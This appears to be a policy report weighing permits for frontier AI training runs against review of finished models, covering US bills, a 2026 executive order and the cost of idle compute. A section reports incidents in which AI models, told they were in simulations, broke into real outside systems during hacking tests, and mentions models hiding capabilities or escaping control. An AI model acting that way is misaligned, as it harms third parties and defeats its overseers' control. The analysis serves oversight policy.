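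One advantage of this gradual path is that officials would read several years of plans before they had to reject one. Another is that a government could stop partway if the risks turn out to be small. But the path assumes that danger will grow slowly enough for the law to keep up. Belfield wrote the proposal in September 2024, before the two fastest-moving measures of AI hacking ability described earlier existed.

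Belfield would enforce the system through access to chips. Governments would let a company accumulate the chips for a frontier run only if it accepted oversight. To catch secret runs, auditors could send small cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported run or with serving customers, so the auditors would have to check the result against other records. The method would reveal whether a chip was in use without revealing what it was computing.

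### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a much stricter measure, an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders announced the plan on 3 September, the day OpenAI released its Astra model. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek such a ban. He and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September. It is H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate, according to Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI*, a petition supporting it.

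The bill has a permanent part and a temporary part. The permanent part bans building or deploying artificial superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines this as a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The temporary part would immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, a model from early 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations, so the pause would cover runs half that size.

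Press accounts differ in how they describe the permission companies would need after the pause. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Stan describes a charter, issued by the department, that companies would need to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives the fullest account, in which the department would have to write rules requiring firms to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

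The three accounts are compatible. A company would need a charter to train any advanced model, a plan on file before it began work on each new project, and final approval for the finished model. None of the accounts mentions a power to refuse a particular run by a chartered company, though the department might be able to create one through its rules. On this reading, the bill is closer to Blumenthal and Hawley's company licence, with a ban and a pause added, than to the Training Authorization in *Certified Safe*.

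A person who violated or tried to evade the pause or the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as legal action that forces the company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence someone had built, according to Senator Bernie Sanders's office.

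### What the ban would cover

The definition of superintelligence is harder to apply than the compute threshold, because a developer can calculate compute before training but can only guess at how the model will compare with people. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used an even broader definition, which covered any system that could match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. If Brockman was right, a model already on sale might have met the summary's definition.

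Roll Call also reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to watch for, which would prompt an investigation rather than make the model illegal. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that by the sponsors' own account, AI systems already in use have the traits the bill would ban.

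The comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't help here, because people who build a bomb know what they are building, whereas a developer might discover only after months of training that it had made something illegal. A supporter could reply that this uncertainty is useful because it would keep developers well away from the boundary. But a fairer law would punish developers for starting a run above the threshold without permission, and would require them to report and secure a model that unexpectedly crossed the boundary. Punishing them for having made such a model would give them a strong reason to hide the test results.

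### Support and prospects

Fortune reported that employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, thought superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and that nobody should take the gamble. The Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. These endorsements are notable because the bill could stop the signers' own work, but they are not evidence of how many colleagues agree.

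Some groups that worry about the same risks did not fully support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". In September, Fortune described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules. President Trump had also resisted calls for more oversight.

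The November 2026 elections could not improve those odds for the current bill, because the winners take their seats only when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. The sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and if Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Parts of the bill may have a better chance separately. Several possible presidential candidates released AI plans in September, and Newsom ordered California's officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies.

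| Proposal | Training it covers | Duty before training | Can officials refuse the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework | Sophisticated general-purpose models | Licence for the company | Only by refusing the licence |
| SB 1047 | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Security, shutdown capability and a written plan | No |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill | Systems in the high tiers of concern | Permit | Yes |
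| *Certified Safe* | Runs above a large compute threshold | Authorisation for the run | Yes |
| Belfield's last stage | Frontier runs | Approval of a safety case | Yes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 operations or more | Charter for the company and a plan for development | All runs during the pause, then by refusing a charter |

### Judging a model that does not exist

Critics of permits argue that a reviewer can't judge a model before it is trained. They say forecasts of dangerous abilities are poor, so a regulator who relied on them would refuse some harmless runs and approve some dangerous ones.

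As an invented example, suppose that 20 of every 1,000 planned runs are too dangerous to go ahead as planned. The regulator's forecast flags 70% of these, or 14 runs, and wrongly flags 20% of the 980 harmless runs, or 196. If the regulator refuses all 210 flagged runs, it blocks 14 harmless runs for every dangerous one.

That is still worthwhile if one dangerous run does more than 14 times as much damage as refusing one harmless run. Someone who expects a dangerous model to kill millions of people will easily accept this, but someone who expects a few billion dollars of losses from cyberattacks will not, because refusing a good frontier model might also cost society billions. When forecasts are poor, the case for permits therefore depends on how bad the worst outcomes are, which is what experts disagree about most.

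The regulator could also let all 210 flagged runs go ahead on the condition that developers strengthen security and test more often, which would be far less burdensome than blocking the runs. It could check the security and shutdown plans without needing a forecast.

A critic could answer that SB 1047 would have required the same measures without making anyone wait for permission. This seems right for most of a safety plan. If a company tests its model badly, a regulator or court can order better tests before release. Security is different because nobody can recover stolen weights, and penalizing the company afterwards doesn't help. The best case for requiring permission is therefore limited to security. Inspectors would check the protection of the weights before the run and could refuse permission to a company that fails.

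### Start-ups and established companies

Permits can protect the companies that already have them, because a large developer can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a start-up may not. When Altman asked Congress to require licences in 2023, OpenAI was already the market leader, so critics had reason to suspect self-interest.

Belfield replies that the rules would apply only to very large companies. Frontier runs cost so much that governments could concentrate on the five to ten biggest developers, each of which does only one or two such runs a year, and compliance would be a small part of the cost. This argument is sound for a threshold that rises with the frontier but weak for one fixed at 10^25 FLOP. At the efficiency and rental prices used for the hypothetical run, a run of that size would take about seven million chip-hours and cost between $11 million and $21 million. Many start-ups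 can raise that much, and the price falls as chips improve.

SB 1047 covered new models whose training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Because of the cost condition, runs just above 10^26 FLOP would have fallen outside the law as computing power became cheaper. The drawback is that a dangerous model might also have become cheap enough to be exempt.

A permit office would also hold valuable secrets. An official who had read every developer's training plans could take that knowledge to a rival, so *Certified Safe* recommends strict rules on information and staff. Small companies would have the most to lose if a new method were their only advantage.

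### Rivals abroad

If the United States stops or slows its own training runs, developers elsewhere may catch up. Trump made this argument at the United Nations in September 2026, saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins". According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

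The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would direct the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls against the development of superintelligence abroad, but the American pause would not depend on the success of those efforts. This is a serious weakness if the pause lasts long, since other governments would have little reason to bargain over something the United States had already given up. Supporters could say that a country is more believable when it asks others to pause if it has already made its own companies do so.

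To give other countries a reason to join, Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Belfield thinks this is feasible because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, while each item on the list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield concedes that the agreement would be less effective if developers learned to train frontier models on ordinary chips or spread runs across many small sites.

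The race is also a reason to make some training conditional on security, though not to pause training in general, because a foreign government can catch up by stealing an American model as well as by training its own. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 met the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a developer can probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Stopping the best state hackers requires the fifth level. A permit that made companies improve their security might delay an American training run by some weeks and delay a rival by much longer.

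### Power over research

A permit requirement means a company has to persuade an official before it can begin training, even though it has harmed nobody. Normally, a company may do what the law does not forbid, and the government has to prove a violation.

The official's reasons may have little to do with safety. A government could delay a company that had criticised it, or hint that a permit would come sooner if the model avoided certain political opinions. Supporters of a permit system should also be willing to see their opponents run it, because every later administration would inherit the power, and policy can change as much as it did between Biden and Trump in January 2025.

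Both supporters and opponents of licensing AI training can draw on the history of drug regulation. *Certified Safe* recounts how a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans in 1937. A year later, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse one. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required proof that drugs worked. The products the FDA regulates now account for a fifth of American consumer spending. Supporters can argue that the agency gained its powers because people had died without them, while opponents can argue that its history shows how far a modest licensing power can grow.

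Congress can limit the danger by listing the only grounds for refusal in the statute, requiring written reasons and giving companies a quick appeal to a court. Narrow grounds are much easier to write for security than for safety in general. A judge can decide whether a company met a published security standard, but has little basis for deciding whether a plan was "acceptably safe", and would probably defer to the regulator.

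### Expertise in the agency

Most people who understand frontier training work for the companies that do it, at salaries no government pays. A regulator without enough of these people could approve whatever it received, or refuse anything it didn't understand.

*Certified Safe* argues that approval partly corrects this imbalance, because the developer has to supply the evidence and the agency only has to judge whether it is convincing. By Belfield's figures, the agency would review 5 to 20 frontier runs a year, which a small group of specialists could handle. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would add many cheaper runs and leave the same specialists less time for each.

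Even an experienced regulator can depend too much on the companies it oversees. The FAA had certified aircraft for decades when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and it had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Two of these planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator that relied on developers to design the tests and explain the results would risk the same lack of independence from its first day.

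The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act deals with the lack of expertise by stopping advanced work until the new department is ready. That could take a long time. The Commerce Department had not finished its much simpler reporting rule under Executive Order 14110 when Trump revoked the order. Congress could extend the pause indefinitely, without voting to, by refusing to fund the new department's staff. A president who disliked the pause could declare a barely functioning department fully staffed.

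## The case for reviewing finished models instead

Many critics of permits would rather have reviewers assess the finished model. They argue that testers can examine it directly, that most harm comes from people using it, that a release date is easier to identify than the start of training, and that planned compute predicts danger poorly. Most recent American measures at least partly follow this reasoning.

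### What testers gain by waiting

In the invented example of 1,000 planned runs, a forecast flagged 14 of the 20 dangerous runs and 196 of the 980 harmless ones. Suppose tests of the finished models catch 19 of the 20 dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 20 (2%) of the harmless ones. A regulator who relied on the tests would block roughly one harmless model for each dangerous one, instead of 14, and would miss one dangerous model instead of six. These error rates are made up, but tests of a real model should be much more accurate than a forecast from a training plan. The experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues also had more faith in audits before release than in risk assessments before development.

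Officials already have some practice testing models before deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models that developers submit voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes a mandatory check.

Reviewing a finished model still leaves much uncertain. Biology studies are slow, the developer may change the model after the tests, and the model might hide what it can do. But a review before training would face the same problems with less evidence.

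### Use begins before release

Stored weights harm nobody, and most everyday misuse happens after release because release can give millions of people access to a model. This supports reviewing a model before its first use rather than just before release, since testers, staff or a thief may use it before any customer does. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required tests before internal use as well as before release.

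The argument also concerns where harm occurs most often, but one theft by a hostile government could matter more than thousands of minor frauds.

### When a model counts as released

Outsiders can see a public release, and the developer can't plausibly deny that it happened. The start of training is much less visible, and a developer that improves an old model in ten rounds of post-training has no single start date to report. But companies now often release models in stages, which makes the release date less clear too.

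Suppose a developer gives a new model to 50 companies to find flaws in their own software, then sells it to the public two months later. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, counts any access outside the developer's custody as deployment, so its duty would apply before the 50 companies got the model. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. The exception shouldn't apply here, because the companies are using the model for their own purposes, but a developer could try to describe the arrangement as an evaluation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order behind the federal voluntary framework, provides for government access before trusted partners receive the model.

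A legislature has to define release as carefully as it would define the start of a training run. The main advantage of requiring review at release is that outsiders can more easily catch a company that skips it.

### Compute as a filter

Critics, including Governor Newsom in his veto of SB 1047, are right that compute is a poor indicator of whether a particular model is dangerous. Improvements made after pretraining make it even less reliable.

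Yet S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act use 10^26 operations to decide which models they cover. A threshold good enough to select models for testing is also good enough to select runs for notification. The objection is much stronger against a permit that officials could refuse because of a run's size alone.

Waiting until training is finished allows a better choice of which models to review, because the choice can be based on test results. Under the 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability.

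### S. 2938 and compulsory testing

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI companies in 2023, introduced S. 2938 on 29 September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying a covered model unless they took part. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

The bill sets no pass mark. The department would report the risks it found to the developer, which could then release the model whatever the report concluded, as long as it had cooperated. Officials could also ask about a run before it began, because the bill defines a developer to include anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of a covered system, and developers must give the department code, training data and technical details on request. But officials would have to know about the run already, because the bill requires no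 advance notice.

The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In the first year, the department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements. The sponsors seem to have moved from wanting to license companies to wanting to collect evidence first.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the FRONTIER Act, whose text dates from 22 July 2026. An earlier draft, which he wrote with Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July text overrides state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting with no end date.

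A developer's main public duty under the bill is to publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The 10^26 threshold includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer could not avoid it by dividing the work into rounds.

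Other duties also cover internal use. Large developers, which the bill defines by their revenue and their spending on AI over three years, must publish and follow a safety framework. In it, they must explain how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model and "whether to internally utilize such model". They must normally send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use at least every three months. The largest developers must also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their precautions continuously, including for internal use, and report at least every six months.

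None of these provisions requires a company to get an outsider's consent before its staff start using a new model. A company on the three-month schedule could use a new model for most of a quarter before the department received a summary covering it.

Large developers must also register before they "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model. The registration statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nothing about planned runs, so registering does not amount to getting a run approved. The penalty for developing a frontier model without registering is $10,000 a day, or $700,000 for the hypothetical 70-day run, which is less than 1% of the cost of the computing power.

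The bill's emergency powers are much stronger. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals. The Secretary could therefore halt a run that was already under way, although the wording leaves room for dispute about how early in the run. The bill defines a "frontier model" as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which the hypothetical run reaches on its fifty-ninth day. A court would probably read "development" to include earlier work, since the bill's definition of a developer covers companies that have only started training.

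An order would also normally apply to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. If the order suspended development, it could block a successor's training run before it started. Even then, the Secretary would be acting on evidence about an existing model.

### The Senate draft

A separate group of senators was negotiating a stricter bill in September 2026. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the bill would create a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) added that the commerce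 secretary might get the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

The veto would apply at release, but the duty of care could affect design choices made before training. A company that left dangerous material in its training data might have to explain why that was reasonable. The bill's wording would determine whether officials could demand that explanation before training, but nobody had published a text by 14 September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

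The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to examine the most powerful models. Gold (2026) wrote in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the bill was the most likely way to get action that year, but expected it to be difficult to pass. President Trump still opposed federal legislation at the end of September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

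### The federal framework of 2026

Trump signed the executive order on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, under which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Developers could also ask during a model's development whether it would count as covered. The order says that its section on the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or permits for developing or releasing models.

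The length of the window was contentious. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. If the $5 billion model described earlier earned its revenue evenly over a year, a 90-day delay would postpone about $1.2 billion of it, a 30-day delay about $410 million and a 14-day delay about $190 million. The delay could be shorter if officials tested the model alongside the company's staff. But 30 days is too short for a large study of how much the model helps people with biology, unless the researchers prepare in advance.

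The administration finished the framework in August. The companies at a White House meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had chosen not to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

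Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account of the final version, in which officials from several parts of the administration review models for 30 days before release. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them. If the limits apply to the developer's own staff, the framework restricts internal use as well as release. It excludes open models and does not clearly define a national security risk.

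Some critics doubt that the framework is voluntary. In June, the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that officials had vetted, under government pressure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the order had in practice created an involuntary licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached much the same conclusion from the political left.

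Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute. That may be true of a formal rule, but if a company gives in to an informal request, a court has little to review. The James Madison Institute warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for later administrations. That warning applies to release vetoes as well as training permits, so reviewing finished models instead doesn't remove the danger.

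### State laws

The law firm Pillsbury notes that California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and Illinois has passed one too. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, again defined by a threshold of 10^26 operations. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

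| Measure | What triggers the duty | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (proposed) | Testing: access outside the developer's custody. Information: a request from officials, possibly before training | Not through the ban on deployment |
| FRONTIER Act, public report (proposed) | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | No |
| FRONTIER Act, framework and regular reports (proposed) | The developer's size, then a fixed schedule | Yes |
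| Senate draft (under negotiation in September 2026) | Duty of care: developing one of the most advanced models. Veto: a finding that a model is unsafe to release | Unsettled |
| Federal framework (voluntary) | The NSA's designation of a model, then its planned release | Yes, if the access limits cover the developer's staff |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Report: deployment. Framework and summaries: the developer's size | Yes |

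### Break-ins during testing

Events in 2026 exposed the main weakness of a check at release. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

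OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, says the breach exposed the federal framework's lack of a process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. Duball, citing The New York Times, reports that staff had raised concerns about model security months earlier and that executives had called for faster testing, which then ran without adequate security checks.

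A public report due at deployment would have come too late to prevent a break-in during testing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have had 72 hours to report any incident that met the bill's definition, which includes loss of control of a model. That incident report would have helped officials respond, but only after the damage was done.

Around 29 September, six developers signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls, including some to stop models from hacking. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

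### What an earlier check would have changed

These incidents show that outside systems need protection before a model's release, but not that the review has to come before training. In the four Claude cases, the immediate problem was a test environment with a connection it should not have had. An inspector could have looked for that connection shortly before the test. An official reading a training plan months earlier would probably have missed it, because the developer might not yet have built the environment.

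Suppose the developer of the hypothetical 70-day run plans its first realistic hacking test for day 35. Inspectors could examine the test network during the first five weeks of training without leaving any chips idle. They could make a similar check before staff gave the model access to the company's other systems.

A supporter of early review could reply that developers test saved copies so often that a "before testing" deadline would be hard to enforce, and that it might be simpler to make every developer prove before launch that it can isolate its tests. That may be more convenient, but the developer would still have to check each new environment, because one wrong setting can undo a good general plan.

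The incidents also weaken the assumption that testing a finished model is harmless. A law that requires more tests of hacking ability creates more chances for something to go wrong, whether the company or a government laboratory runs the tests, so whoever runs them needs to do so in a strongly isolated environment.

### Risks that only an early review can address

The risk of theft remains the clearest reason for a check before training. Inspectors could check security during the first few days of a run, but only a check before launch is certain to come before there is anything worth stealing.

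A reviewer who wants a change to the training data or the basic design has to ask early, unless post-training can fix the problem cheaply. An early review would also come before most of the money for the run is spent, when that spending can't yet add to the pressure to release the model.

Some dangers might arise during training. In reinforcement learning, developers may let a model act on computer systems for long periods, and it could do damage there before anyone formally tests it. But a check before reinforcement learning begins would usually be early enough, and the reviewer would have a pretrained model to examine.

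The remaining case is a model so dangerous that nobody should create it, which is the concern behind the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. If such a model could escape its developer's control, running it for testing might be the most dangerous step. Only refusing the training run beforehand or halting it partway through would prevent that. But officials would have to base a refusal on a forecast, and such forecasts are still unreliable.

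## What it costs to hold computing power while a review is pending

A review costs little if inspectors can finish it while builders are still installing the chips, but much more if a finished cluster has to wait for the result. The cost of the wait depends on the cluster's price, how long its chips stay useful and what else the developer can do with them in the meantime.

### A formula for the daily cost

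The cost of keeping a cluster waiting for one day is:

cost per day = s × (P/L + F + O − E)

- P is the price of the cluster, including the building and its power and cooling equipment.
- L is its useful life in days.
- F is the daily cost of financing, meaning interest on loans and the return that investors expect.
- O is the normal daily operating bill, including electricity, staff, maintenance and taxes.
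- E is the electricity saved because idle chips draw less power.
- s is the share of the cluster left idle. If the chips do other work that is worth 80% as much as the planned run, s is 0.2.

The purchase price is a sunk cost, but it still helps measure the cost of waiting. Newer chips make a cluster obsolete whether or not anyone uses it, so each day of waiting uses up a day of its useful life. The purchase price divided by the useful life in days (P/L) estimates what that day was worth. If the chips could have earned more than this, the true cost is higher, so rental prices are a useful check.

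### The price and life of a one-gigawatt cluster

The research firm Bernstein estimated in October 2026 that a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems costs $39.5 billion, according to 东方财富网's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), a Chinese news report. A single Rubin chip costs about $55,000, and a rack of 72, with its memory, networking and cooling, costs $7.52 million. The site needs about 3,557 racks, or 256,000 chips, and the racks cost $26.8 billion in total. Land, buildings, power equipment and general cooling cost the other $12.7 billion.

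Several other estimates are higher. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) uses $50 billion per gigawatt, and Epoch AI uses $44 billion. In 2025, Nvidia estimated $50–60 billion and Bernstein about $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). The estimates differ partly because they define a gigawatt differently. Bernstein counts all the power the site receives, about 78% of which reaches the AI racks, whereas Epoch AI counts only the servers' power. Bernstein's estimate works out at about $51 billion per gigawatt of rack power.

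Sources disagree more about how long the chips last. CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post from a Princeton research centre, puts their useful life at one to three years because of physical wear and rapid obsolescence. Companies assume longer lives in their accounts. According to Bernstein, Google uses six years for servers, Amazon five and Meta four to five. Goedecke cites Google's statement that some of its eight-year-old AI chips are still fully used. Goedecke also cites a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Both companies benefit if investors believe that chips last, but A100s are still easy to rent.

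By the usual test, described in Fortune (2026), a working chip is economically obsolete once its revenue no longer covers the costs of buying, running and financing it. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last top-ten model trained on it. For the five modern designs that developers seem to have stopped using for frontier training, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. Older chips can still run experiments or serve customers, so five years is a reasonable middle estimate of a chip's economic life.

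The table uses Bernstein's prices. The building's 15-year life, the 8% cost of capital, the $1 million a day for staff, maintenance and taxes, and the share of electricity saved are assumptions for this example.

| Item | Basis | Millions of dollars per day |
|---|---|---|
| Computing systems | $26.8 billion over 5 years | 14.7 |
| Building, power and cooling | $12.7 billion over 15 years | 2.3 |
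| Financing | 8% a year on half the price, the average value over the cluster's life | 4.3 |
| Operating costs | $1.3 billion a year for electricity, plus $1 million a day | 4.6 |
| Electricity saved | Half the electricity bill | −1.8 |
| Total if every chip is idle | | 24.1 |

Epoch AI's separate model of a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment gives nearly the same result: $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $23.3 million a day for the full gigawatt. The match is partly coincidental, because Epoch AI assumes older Nvidia systems and much cheaper electricity. In its model, the cost is about $13 billion a year ($36 million a day) if the computing equipment lasts three years, and $7 billion a year ($19 million a day) if it lasts seven. By comparison, Bernstein's estimate includes only $3.6 million a day for electricity, even at a fairly high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

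### Delays of 30 days, 90 days and a year

The hypothetical 70-day run described earlier uses a much smaller cluster of 50,000 H100s. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the network, the cluster needs roughly 70 megawatts. In an earlier version of Epoch AI's model, an H100 data centre costs $10.8 million per megawatt a year, or $2.1 million a day for this cluster. Subtracting the electricity saved while the chips are idle leaves about $2 million a day.

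| Cluster, with every chip idle | Per day | 30 days | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gigawatt, computing systems last 5 years | $24.1 million | $720 million | $2.2 billion | $8.8 billion |
| One gigawatt, computing systems last 3 years | $33.9 million | $1.0 billion | $3.1 billion | $12.4 billion |
| 50,000 H100s | $2.0 million | $60 million | $180 million | $730 million |

Leaving the smaller cluster fully idle for 90 days would cost about as much as the run itself, because an idle chip costs its owner almost as much per day as a busy one.

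### Rental prices as a check

The formula's figure of $2 million a day for the 50,000 H100s is near the bottom of the $1.8 million to $3.6 million range given earlier for renting them.

The cost of the larger cluster can be checked against two contracts from 2026. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February, rents out part of its Colossus complex in Memphis. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, and Google $920 million a month for about 110,000. That is about $5.30 per chip-hour for Anthropic and $11.50 for Google. The prices are hard to compare because the chips may differ and because, according to The Next Web, Google's contract also covers processors and memory.

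The total in the table equals $3.90 per chip-hour for the 256,000 Rubin chips. At Anthropic's price they would rent for $32 million a day, and at Google's price $70 million. The formula therefore probably understates the loss when chips are scarce. An analyst at the rating agency Moody's told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX can charge a premium because customers need computing power immediately. If supply catches up with demand, rents could fall below the cost of ownership, and the formula would then overstate the loss.

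A developer that rents chips also has to pay for them during a review. If Anthropic left all of its SpaceX chips idle, it would pay about $1.2 billion in rent over 30 days and $3.7 billion over 90. Either side can cancel the contract with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic wouldn't have to pay the full $15 billion for an idle year. But if it cancelled, it might struggle to replace the chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described clusters as hard to rent.

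### Other work for a waiting cluster

When chips are scarce, each idle day costs more, but a cluster is also less likely to sit idle because somebody will want to use it.

The developer itself is the most obvious user of the held computing power, since final training runs normally take up only a small part of its research computing. It can often do its other experiments first and the large run afterwards, which wastes very little if the total number of chip-hours stays the same. It can also train smaller models or generate synthetic data. Some work has to wait, such as post-training the new model or using it to produce data for the next one.

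The company could also use the chips to serve customers, especially if it currently limits how much they can use its models. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that running models for users brings in $100 billion per gigawatt a year, or $274 million a day. This is an analysts' figure for a market short of capacity, and an extra gigawatt would earn that much only if enough customers were waiting to pay the same prices. But even a tenth of that revenue would more than cover the cost of holding the chips.

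Renting to outsiders takes longer to arrange. According to SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, quoted by Willison (2026), the company was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while leasing capacity at its two Colossus sites to Anthropic, so one complex can be used for both training and leasing. But Anthropic's capacity was to increase over May and June, at a reduced fee, and SpaceX must give 90 days' notice to get it back. On those terms, leasing out computing power makes sense during a year's delay but not during a 30-day one.

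The chips are more likely to stand idle if nobody knows when the review will end. A developer with a fixed date can schedule other work until then. If permission could arrive on any day, the developer may keep the cluster free or run only short jobs that it can interrupt. Engineers also need time to change the software and retest the hardware before the main run.

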